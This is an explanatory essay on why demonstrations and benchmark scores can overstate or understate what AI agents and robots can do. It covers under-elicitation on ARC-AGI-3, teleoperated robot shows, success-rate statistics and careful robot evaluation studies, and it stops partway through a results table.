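# The gap between what AI agents and robots are shown to do and what they can do

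## What does it mean for a system to have an ability it has not shown?

People learn what AI systems can do mainly from demonstrations and evaluations. A demonstration shows a system at work, and is usually chosen and arranged by whoever presents it. An evaluation is a test with fixed tasks and scoring, meant to measure an ability. Both record what a system did under certain conditions, but buyers, regulators and researchers usually want to know what it would do under others. The record can overstate a system's ability, as some videos of demonstrations do, or understate it, as some test scores do.

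Boston Dynamics has described filming two of its Atlas humanoid robots on an obstacle course. The routine lasts almost 90 seconds and includes a vault over a balance beam and a pair of synchronized backflips. During filming, Atlas landed the vault about half the time. On the other runs it cleared the beam but lost its balance and fell backward, and the crew kept filming until they had a take everybody liked. Nothing in such a film is false, but viewers can't tell from it how often the robot fails. More recently, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) presents clips of robots turning a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. To its credit, the company gives the average success rate, 52%, on the same page.

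The opposite error occurred in July 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record grew long, the oldest moves too. The model therefore started each turn without the plans it had made on the previous one. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and had the software summarize old history instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3%.

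OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later found a similar gap with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning. With the model set to low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, so the lower score alone would have given a badly wrong idea of what the model could do.

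### The systems and their parts

A model here is a trained network that turns an input into an output. A large language model only takes in text and gives a score to every possible next piece of text. It has no tools and no memory of earlier sessions unless other software supplies them.

That other software is the scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) define it in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* as a program that coordinates calls to the model and handles perception, memory, tool use and error recovery for it. A model and a scaffold together make an agent, which is a system that works on a task over many steps and sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

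A robot policy is a program or trained network that turns what a robot senses into movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a trained policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Physical Intelligence trained its VLA π0.6 further for each task in its clips, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks. A general-purpose model can also serve as the policy if it has a suitable scaffold. *Embo-Harness* (2026) divides such a scaffold into the prompts and images the model receives, how it plans, how its outputs become movements, and the tools it can call, which may include other robot policies.

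In teleoperation, a person controls a robot directly from a distance. Fortune (2025) reports that at a Tesla event in 2024, some of the company's Optimus robots mingled with guests while people apparently steered them remotely, which Tesla had not advertised. A teleoperated demonstration shows what a robot's motors and hands can do, but very little about its policy, the software that chooses its actions when no person is controlling it.

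A system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when someone directed it to do that task under stated conditions. A latent capability is one that demonstrations and tests have not yet shown. Elicitation is the work of getting a system to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing time or training. Under-elicitation is a low score caused by too little of that work rather than by a missing capability, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% is a clear case. Because a capability is defined by what a system would do, nobody can observe it directly.

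### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows how to conjugate "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that people who compare machines with humans have neglected this distinction, and uses two cases from psychology to show how it works in practice.

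Babies drop their favorite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. They may know nothing of gravity, or they may only have poor control of their hands. To test infants without requiring them to use their hands, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers brought up a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. In this case the failure remained after the obvious obstacle was removed, which made it much safer to conclude that the ability was missing.

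*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes three kinds of obstacle that can keep a language model from showing an ability it has. First, a test may make an irrelevant demand. A model often does worse when it has to answer "1" or "2" to say which sentence is better English than when researchers check whether it gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". Second, a model may fail a problem because it can take too few computational steps, and get it right when allowed more. Third, one process inside the network may interfere with another, as when memorized answers get in the way of a general rule for addition that the network has already learned.

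One group of researchers found that people did better than language models at keeping subject and verb in agreement across deeply nested clauses. The comparison was unfair because the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none of these. With a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as the people or better.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports a debate about whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to machines. A model's probabilities for the next word follow strictly from its weights and the preceding text, and the computation runs in full every time, so it is not obvious how a model could make a slip of the tongue. The paper suggests that competence lies in those probabilities and performance in the model's answers to prompts. This works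 well for grammar, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for an agent that files expense reports, or for a robot.

People can also be biased for or against machines when judging their abilities. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that researchers may excuse human mistakes as performance errors while treating a model's mistakes as evidence against its competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this kind of bias alongside the opposite one, attributing human traits to machines too readily. Films of robots can encourage the second bias. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says that a dance move by a robot arm may just look cool, while the same move by a humanoid leads viewers to assume more than they should.

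### Would it succeed if it tried?

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They reach this definition by arguing against simpler ones.

An ability requires reliable success. If one correct output were enough, a program that picks every word at random would have nearly every ability, since it has some tiny chance of producing any text. But reliable success alone is not enough. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer every time without adding the numbers. Harding and Sharadin therefore count only the cases where the best explanation of a model's output is that the output is directed at the task. On their account, the model has the capability if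 there are some background conditions (prompt, settings, surrounding software) under which it reliably succeeds in those cases.

"Trying" in this sense requires no will or intention. The proposed test looks only at behavior. The output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task and stay the same when the evaluator alters something that doesn't. If the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will change its answer from 57 to 58, while a model told to always output 57 will not. If the evaluator writes "plus" instead of "+", a model that is adding will keep its answer, while one told to output a random number between 50 and 60 probably won't. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test and measures reliability on the rest.

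The account makes sense of some otherwise awkward cases. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, and barely changes its chance of success when it does try. A filter that blocks bad outputs before the user sees them removes the ability from the product but not from the model.

In the 1960s Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer pointed out that a person might be unable to try something even though they would succeed if they tried. The same objection applies to AI. If training against hate speech worked so perfectly that no prompt could get a model to attempt it, most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin's solution is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result. For a language model, they count an action as available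 to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This solution seems right, but it makes having an ability a matter of degree.

They also concede that behavior alone will always fit more than one explanation, and that the test has nothing to hold constant for some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters. In those cases an evaluator may have to look at the computation inside the model.

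The most practical dispute is over how much help counts as "some background conditions". ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games and then ran them on the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with such a harness, but scored 0.0% with and without it on another. On a generous reading, the model could play the first game all along. ARC Prize thought that a tailored harness mostly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Harding and Sharadin would probably agree in part, since they hold that a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model. François Chollet, who reviewed ARC Prize's Astra report, proposed a workable rule in a reply quoted by The Decoder. He said that general-purpose settings are fair if nobody developed them for the benchmark and every customer can use them.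 By that standard, the 38.3% can be credited to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 97.1% has to be credited to Opus 4.6 together with its harness. Further training raises the same difficulty, because it may teach an ability instead of revealing one.

Some researchers define capability without the "would". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, so anyone can observe it. On this view, however, 13.3% and 38.3% are just results under two protocols, and it makes no sense to say that the lower result missed an ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) instead describes a capability as a hidden property of the system that, together with a task's difficulty, predicts success. This suits skills that come in levels, but it needs many graded tasks before it predicts much. Only the conditional account gives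 "an ability it has not shown" a plain meaning, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts it for that kind of use. The account works best when the conditions are written down, as the protocol view requires.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A success is stronger evidence about what a system can do than a failure is. If a system does something once without help, then it is possible for that system to do it, even if it fails later. Help includes a person at the remote controls, an answer that the model memorized in training, and a strategy that someone wrote into the scaffold. For example, ARC Prize itself released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, and that score is not evidence of any model's ability.

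A failure has many possible causes. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, misunderstood the required answer format, run out of time, lost its notes because the software deleted them, or been unlucky on that attempt. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, an evaluator has to rule out every other cause, usually with a separate experiment for each, and can never be sure that the list is complete. Sometimes the cause is plain. Physical Intelligence did not attempt to turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it, because its robot's gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The robot can't do the task with that gripper, but the same policy may be able to do it with a smaller one.

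Even so, a single success is not very informative about the future. It shows that the chance of success is above zero, but for most purposes people need to know how high it is.

### The same success rate for two users

If a system has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, and no attempt affects another, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 89%. With success rate p and k attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all ten attempts succeed is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

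| Success rate | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

The middle column matters to someone who can retry freely. A programmer whose automatic tests pick out the one working version can throw away the other nine. An intruder needs to get into a computer network only once, provided that the failed attempts don't set off an alarm. A film crew can also retry and show only a successful take, so a vault that works half the time looks perfect on screen.

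The right-hand column matters to someone who depends on the system, such as the owner of a robot that carries ten glasses to the table or a company whose agent pays ten invoices. For them, even 90% is poor. The same multiplication applies within one long task if every step has to work. The Atlas controls lead made this point about the 90 seconds of running and jumping, where each move has its own small chance of failure. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who proposed the tasks that Physical Intelligence attempted, told Scientific American that a lab video is a long way from a product. Holson gave the example of Waymo, which had cars driving on roads in 2009 but did not sell Holson a ride until 2024.

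The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that every attempt has the same chance of success. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows how one pass rate can cover two different situations. A score of 20% on ten tasks might mean that the system solves each task one time in five. It might also mean that the system always solves two of them and never solves the other eight, in which case retrying gains nothing, and someone who needs only those two tasks can rely on it completely. Retrying is also of little use to someone who can't recognize a success, because ten attempts at a 20% success rate produce about two right answers and no way to tell which they are.

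Researchers disagree on how high a success rate must be to count as a capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "accuracy" for the chance of success in one attempt and "capability" for whether at least one of many attempts gives a right answer. It counts a question as within a model's range if the chance of success per attempt exceeds a threshold of between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is stricter and requires a success rate solidly above zero. It treats a task as effectively impossible for a model after 128 attempts without a success, though by its own calculation the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, a hundred attempts would have roughly a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

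Whether the system with a 20% success rate "can do" the task depends on how many attempts it gets and whether anyone can check the results, so a claim about its ability should state both. It will usually succeed at least once in ten attempts, and a reliable check can identify the success, but it will usually fail if it gets only one attempt.

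## What do robot videos and staged shows leave out?

A robot video seldom includes the number of attempts it took, and it may also omit that a person steered the robot or that the footage was sped up. The table lists six circumstances that lead viewers to expect too much and what a maker could disclose about each.

| Circumstance | What a viewer may infer | What the film supports | What disclosure would settle it |
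|---|---|---|---|
| A person steered the robot | The robot chose its own actions | The robot's body can make these movements | Who or what was in control in each scene |
| The crew filmed many attempts | It works nearly every time | It has worked once | The number of attempts and failures |
| The film runs faster than life | It works at a person's pace | It can finish, more slowly | The playback speed, on screen |
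| Cuts join separate attempts | It did the whole job in one go, without help | It can do each part | An unbroken film, or what happened between shots |
| The robot practiced this scene | It would cope in another room | It works with these objects in these places | Whether the room and the objects were new to it |
| The movement involves no objects | It is equally good with its hands | It has the balance and strength for this movement | Results on tasks with unfamiliar objects |

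Playback speed is the simplest omission to disclose. Dipam Patel, who studies robotics at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that robots usually work very slowly, partly for safety, and that companies sometimes state that a video runs at two or four times normal speed. A live audience sees the real pace. In September 2026 at IFA, a consumer electronics fair in Berlin, the company SwitchBot had a robot pick up clothes, put them in a washing machine and close the door. *Laundry, backflips and panda suits* (Issel, 2026) reports that the process was noticeably slow. That pace might not bother owners who are out all day, but it would be a problem for a hotel laundry.

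Cuts in a video can hide human help, such as someone picking up a cup that the robot dropped or putting the robot back at its starting point. Cuts also let a crew film each step separately until it works, so they can quickly produce a flawless video of a job that the robot rarely finishes.

Rehearsal is harder to spot, because a room where the robot has trained looks the same on film as one it has never seen. Patel said that success in a completely new setting would be significantly more impressive. Makers would have to say whether the objects are new as well as the room, since they could film in an unfamiliar kitchen with the same mugs the robot practiced on.

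A live show has no cuts, retakes or changes of speed, but the company can still rehearse it, and a person out of sight can still control the robot.

### Who is in control?

*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), which draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, divides robot control into three types: pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated. A pre-programmed robot follows fixed instructions, while an autonomous one chooses its own actions. A single show can mix all three, which is one reason people disagree about what they saw.

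Tesla showed its remotely steered Optimus robots on October 10, 2024, at a film studio near Los Angeles, where people from outside the company could meet them for the first time. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's Optimus bot stole the show at Tesla's robo-taxi unveil*, Musk wanted guests to see the robot for themselves instead of relying on films made inside Tesla's buildings. The robots poured drinks, chatted and played rock, paper, scissors. Musk told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit, mow the lawn and do anything else they could think of, but he did not mention the operators. When a guest asked one robot about this, its operator replied through the robot that a human was assisting and that it was not yet fully autonomous.

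Accounts differ on how much the operators did. Hetzner describes people in special suits who supplied both the robots' voices and their movements, and concludes that the machines showed no true artificial intelligence. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed people familiar with the event who said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the conversations and games, but that the robots walked by themselves. Benzinga reported that an Optimus engineer named Kovac said the about 20 robots were "human-assisted to some extent". Bloomberg's version is probably closer to the truth, because it is more specific and fits Kovac's description better. Tesla did not answer either outlet's questions before they published.

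One of Bloomberg's sources also said that Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to get the software ready. That would explain why the robots had operators, but not why Musk didn't mention them. Gene Munster, who manages an investment firm and follows Tesla professionally, admitted he had been fooled.

Tesla's videos have also raised the question of whether a person was controlling the robot. In January 2024 Musk shared a clip of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers noticed the operator's hand at the edge of the picture. In October 2025 Musk replied to a clip of the robot practicing martial arts by saying it was "AI, not tele-operated", as Fortune reported. Even if that is true, the robot may not have been able to do anything except the routine it had practiced.

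The company 1X was more open when it launched its home robot NEO on October 28, 2025, for $20,000. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For chores it did not know, owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it. However, they also wrote that NEO would fold laundry and tidy shelves at the press of a button, which a buyer could easily have taken to mean that it already did so alone.

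Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested 1X's humanoid robot, NEO, for an article and a film. In her account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025), NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher. A person with a virtual-reality headset was controlling it from another room. NEO did none of the tasks in the test autonomously, according to Fortune (2025).

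1X's own launch film labeled only some scenes as autonomous. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that the reviewer Marques Brownlee found two such scenes, in which NEO answered the door and put away dishes. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, replied that everything marked as AI in the film was completely autonomous. Viewers had to notice the labels and infer that a person might be steering NEO in the other scenes.

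Daring Fireball called NEO a scam, said it was entirely remote-controlled and predicted that it would never achieve any practical degree of autonomy. If Børnich was right about the two labeled scenes, NEO was not entirely remote-controlled. The prediction may still come true, but a test of what operators did with the robot in 2025 is weak evidence of what its software will do later. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Demo vs Reality Tracker* (2026) judged 1X unusually transparent and its robot's autonomy weak, which seems a fairer reading of the same facts.

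At the IFA fair in September 2026, visitors could see the robots' operators. *Los robots humanoides chinos impresionan en IFA, pero todavía tienen un problema* (Handley, 2026) describes people using hand controllers to direct some of the robots in real time, while other robots performed choreography their makers had programmed in advance. The Chinese company Unitree had its G1 humanoids dance and box. People who watched clips of the fair online may not have seen the operators, because a clip can crop them out.

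The organizer's account, IFA Berlin's *IFA 2026* (2026), calls the robots that played football autonomous but doesn't use the word for those that danced and did backflips on the runway. The Rundown's *IFA's robot runway shows hardware progress as autonomy faces a harder test* notes that this account does not establish how each routine was controlled or how consistently the robots could repeat it. Watching the show gave some evidence of consistency. Issel saw humanoids in panda costumes do backflips repeatedly, but also a robot that looked shaky as it got up from the splits and a robotic dog that fell over.

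### How often do makers say whether a robot acts alone?

On October 28, 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers, and the makers' pages for them, for any statement about whether the robot was autonomous or steered by a person. Figure states that the robot is autonomous in its three videos. AGIBOT partially labels its one video. Five videos have no indication, three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH. Token Runner left the tenth, from 1X, unclassified because it had no captions to read. None of the ten has a statement of when a person is steering.

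This is a small sample, and two companies account for most of it. Only two of the six videos that Token Runner classified from companies other than Boston Dynamics lack a label, and all the fully labeled videos are Figure's. The result also depends on which videos are chosen. Unitree marked one post "Fully Autonomous" in September 2026 but did not label the launch of its H2-X robot that way a month later, which had 14.7 million impressions on X. A check that relies on captions can also miss on-screen labels, such as the one in 1X's 2025 launch film. The count is good evidence that makers have no common labeling practice, but the figure of one half could easily change with another ten videos.

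A robot in an unlabeled video may or may not have been steered by a person. Token Runner could not confirm whether anyone was steering in Unitree's launch film. Patel advises being very skeptical unless a company or research paper explicitly states that the robot is completely autonomous. This is sensible because a maker whose robot acts alone has good reason to say so, though some may not bother.

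Viewers also have to trust a video's labels unless an outsider has checked them. New Market Pitch reports that the American broadcasters CBS and NBC confirmed that Boston Dynamics' Atlas sorted roof-rack parts autonomously at a Hyundai plant. It adds that Hyundai is Boston Dynamics' parent company, so the customer was not independent.

### Why can a backflip be easier than pouring a drink?

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley computer scientist and a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any environment is much harder for a robot than doing a backflip in one stage demonstration. Most of the difficulty comes from the variety of bottles, glasses and environments. A robot could pour from one known bottle into one known glass, always in the same places, by repeating a fixed movement.

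Engineers know nearly everything that matters for a backflip in advance: the robot's weight, the length of its limbs, the strength of its motors and the flatness of the floor. The robot has to correct its balance when it lands, but it can do this by sensing its joints and tilt, without seeing. The engineers can therefore perfect a single movement and expect it to work on a stage similar to the place where they practiced.

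When a robot pours wine from an unfamiliar bottle, it has to use sight and touch to estimate how heavy the bottle is, how fast the wine will come out, and how tall or wide the glass is. It has to adjust its movements as it pours, and a small error in aim spills the wine.

Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, made a similar point about Skild's own film of a robot skipping down a sidewalk. Gordon (2025) reports in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* that Pathak told a conference the robot interacted with nothing but the ground. People who pick up a bottle or walk up stairs, by contrast, continuously correct themselves using vision. The bottle is the better example, since Handley reports that four-legged robots were climbing stairs at IFA nine months later.

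Levine and Pathak both lead companies that are trying to build general-purpose robots, so they benefit if investors are unimpressed by acrobatics. Wai-keung Fung, an academic at Cardiff Metropolitan University, reaches the same conclusion in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026). At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Running that fast without falling is difficult, but the track is predictable and the finish line does not move. A shirt in a laundry basket may be inside out, with one sleeve trapped under another garment, and when a robot lifts one corner, the rest changes shape. According to Fung, no robot system can yet reliably do the whole job, from basket to ironing.

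Acrobatics do show that a robot can keep its balance. Handley was struck by how well the G1 robots at IFA stayed upright after blows and kicks. Blows vary, so a robot that stays on its feet must be reacting to them, even if a person chooses every punch it throws. A household robot will need that kind of balance when a child runs into it, but it will also need to find the sleeve, which boxing doesn't test.

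Viewers often overlook the difference because the robot is shaped like a person, and almost any person who can do a backflip can also pour a drink. Jonathan Hurst, who warned that dancing humanoids mislead viewers in this way, told Ars Technica that many startups take advantage of it to raise money. A human voice probably strengthens the effect. At the Tesla event, the founder of a Tesla owners' club marveled at talking to a robot, but according to Hetzner, the voice belonged to a human operator.

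### What does a steered robot prove?

Omar Qazi, a pro-Tesla influencer, accepted that people had controlled the Optimus robots remotely but argued that the mechanics were a major accomplishment. He challenged critics to build a robot that could walk through a crowd without hurting anyone. The investor Josh Wolfe agreed that remote control with so little delay was worth celebrating, and objected only that Tesla had presented the robots as autonomous. Both are right, because Qazi was talking about the robot's body and Wolfe about its control software.

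When an operator gets a robot to pour a drink by remote control, the robot's body must be capable of the task. Its arms reach far enough, its fingers can hold the glass and its motors are strong enough. If the same robot later fails at the task under its own control, the cause is probably its policy or its sensors. Teleoperation can also show what the hardware can do before any policy exists that can use it.

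A demonstration controlled by a person shows that the robot's sensors are good enough for the task only if the operator relied on them. NEO's operator worked from another room through the robot's cameras, so the cameras must provide enough information for the chores the operator completed. An operator who stands beside the robot with a hand controller can watch it directly, so success is no evidence about the cameras.

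A clumsy teleoperated performance is harder to interpret. NEO may have taken two minutes to fold a shirt because its hands are poor, or because its operator was working through a headset and couldn't feel the cloth. A good autonomous policy might fold faster with the same hands. NEO's slowness is therefore weak evidence about its body and no evidence about what an autonomous policy could do, though Daring Fireball counted it against the product.

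People rarely control the whole robot. NEO's hands have 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, while a hand controller has only a few sticks and buttons. Someone using such a controller can tell a humanoid when to punch but can't direct every joint, so software has to control the rest. If the Optimus robots did walk by themselves in 2024, part of that show was a real test of autonomy. Kovac said one of them fell when a guest's handbag caught its hand, so the show also revealed a weakness. The most informative label would state which parts of the robot a person controlled and in which scenes.

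Makers also defend teleoperation as a way to gather training data. A person guides the robot through a task while the system records the movements and what happens to the objects, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Børnich gave this reason for NEO's operators, and Tesla has trained Optimus with workers in motion-capture suits and headsets. Companies therefore have a good reason to put teleoperated robots in homes before the software is ready. But recording a task is only the first step, and customers who pay $20,000 for NEO can't tell from the recordings how many more it will need.

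Some companies publish long, uninterrupted sequences. In January 2026 Figure reported that its robot had unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher over four minutes, with no human intervention and no resets (a person putting the robot or the objects back in place). If the report is accurate, nobody was steering the robot or helping it between shots. The Rundown points out that Figure gave no success rate for repeated trials in homes. In September 2026 the company published results from 30 homes that were new to its robot, counting an attempt as failed whenever a person had to step in for safety. According to Token Runner, the robot succeeded 56% of the time. Those trials used a newer system, so that rate can't be applied to the dishwasher film, but few people who had watched only the film would have guessed that the newer robot would fail almost half the time.

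## How is a robot's real success rate measured?

Researchers measure a robot's success rate by having it attempt a task many times and counting the successes. Evaluators can easily inflate this rate by accident. If the task is to put a mug on a shelf, an evaluator who hopes a new policy will work may place the mug within easy reach, dismiss a bad run as a technical fault, or count a mug left half off the shelf as a success.

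The Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to prevent this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which reports 1,800 attempts by real robots. The team tested whether a policy learns a task better if it has first learned many others. A large behavior model is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks, and this study used about 1,700 hours of them. The team fine-tuned these models on single tasks and compared them with policies trained on only one task.

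### Running a fair trial

Before the first attempt, evaluators have to set the task, the time limit and what counts as success. The time limit can matter a great deal. Toyota's policies turned a mug right side up more often on real robots than in simulation, which is odd because a simulation is usually more predictable. The simulator stopped every run at a fixed time, while the people running the real robots decided when to stop. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real runs, their success rate fell to a similarly low level.

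The evaluators then vary the starting positions, since putting a mug in the same place every time tests only one movement. Toyota used 50 starting arrangements for each real task. To give every policy the same 50, the evaluators laid a picture of the desired scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until they matched the picture.

The evaluators ran every policy once on each arrangement, in random order, before setting up the next. If they had tested one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, a change in the light could have given one an advantage. They also didn't know which policy was running, so they couldn't be more lenient with one they preferred.

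Finally, every attempt has to count, including the failures. Toyota's evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, which distinguishes a robot that almost finishes from one that does nothing. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, some of them from earlier rounds of testing. They found discrepancies of 2.3% on whether the robot had succeeded and 6.25% across all the questions. With only 50 attempts, errors of that size affect the measured success rate less than chance does.

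### How much do ten successes prove?

A robot that succeeds in ten out of ten attempts may still have a true success rate well below 100%, because it may have been lucky. If its true rate is p, the chance of ten successes in a row is p^10. The usual standard, 95% confidence, rules out any rate that would produce ten successes in a row less than 5% of the time. Setting p^10 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.74, so ten out of ten supports only the claim that the robot succeeds more than about 74% of the time.

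If a robot completes a long run of n attempts without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/n. With a failure rate of f, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. If f were 3/n, that chance would be about e^(−3), or 5%.

| Attempts, all successful | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |
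| 300 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

Most robots fail some of their attempts, so their true success rate could be higher or lower than the measured rate. A robot that succeeds in 25 attempts out of 50 probably has a true rate between about 36% and 64%. Halving that range takes four times as many attempts. If two policies each get 50 attempts and succeed about half the time, one has to beat the other by roughly 20 percentage points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

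Comparing more policies makes it more likely that some pair will appear to differ by luck. With three policies there are three pairs to compare, so Toyota set a stricter standard for each pair to keep the chance of any false difference on a task below 5%. The team did not also correct for the number of tasks. The calculations cover only the one trained copy of each policy that was tested, and a second copy trained the same way might do better or worse.

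### What did Toyota's trials show?

Broad training helped. On three real tasks from that training, the fine-tuned large behavior models clearly beat the single-task policies on two and were indistinguishable from them on the third. Five longer tasks were new to the models, including coring and slicing an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor. The large behavior models had a clearly higher success rate on only two of these, but got clearly further through the task on four. At setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them.

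At least one failure was strange. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 runs. This did not happen when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. Five or ten runs would probably have shown that something was wrong, but not that the failure depended on the conditions.

After the trials, the Toyota team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment. The effect was small under normal conditions, and the corrected model did better than the original when conditions changed, so the error probably didn't create the advantage of broad training.

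The success rates are weak evidence of how the robots would do in a kitchen. The team aimed for tasks that robots would complete about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate, and it avoided scene changes that would have made most runs fail. This was a sensible way to compare policies, but a buyer who wants to know how often a robot will slice an apple needs a different trial.

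### Can evaluators choose their own tasks?

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities set up their own scenes and write their own instructions instead of using standard tasks. All of them used the same type of robot arm. A central server chose two of seven policies at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator ran both from matching starting positions, scored their progress from 0 to 100, and stated which was better and why.

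The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such results into a ranking, gives each policy an ability score θ. The chance that an evaluator prefers policy A to policy B is 1/(1 + e^−(θA − θB)). Two equally able policies each win half the time, while a lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance. The scores used are the ones that best fit all the comparisons. This basic version does not account for the task, although two policies both failing at something very hard is little evidence of which is better. RoboArena therefore adds estimates of how difficult different groups of tasks are for each policy.

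RoboArena's evaluators made 612 comparisons between pairs of policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each of the 612 tasks, for 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from the pairs matched this full ranking more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. The check somewhat favored RoboArena, because the full ranking came from the same scenes as the pairs, while the conventional test used others. Still, 17 tasks are plausibly too few to judge a policy meant to handle almost any task.

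The top-ranked of seven policies may still fail most of the time, so a ranking can't replace a success rate. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also points out that RoboArena used only one type of robot and makes it hard to change one condition while holding the rest constant. Researchers who want to test the effect of moving only the camera usually use simulation.

### What happens when the scene changes slightly?

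LIBERO is the most widely used simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models. It tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects moved so little that a viewer can hardly see the difference. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which had all scored above 90% on the original benchmark. Success rates fell to nearly zero when they moved the objects or modified the task. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never did.

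The robots' movements help explain the scores. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still made nearly the same movement and picked up the salad dressing.

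*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for four of the policies.

| Policy | Original scene | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
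| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
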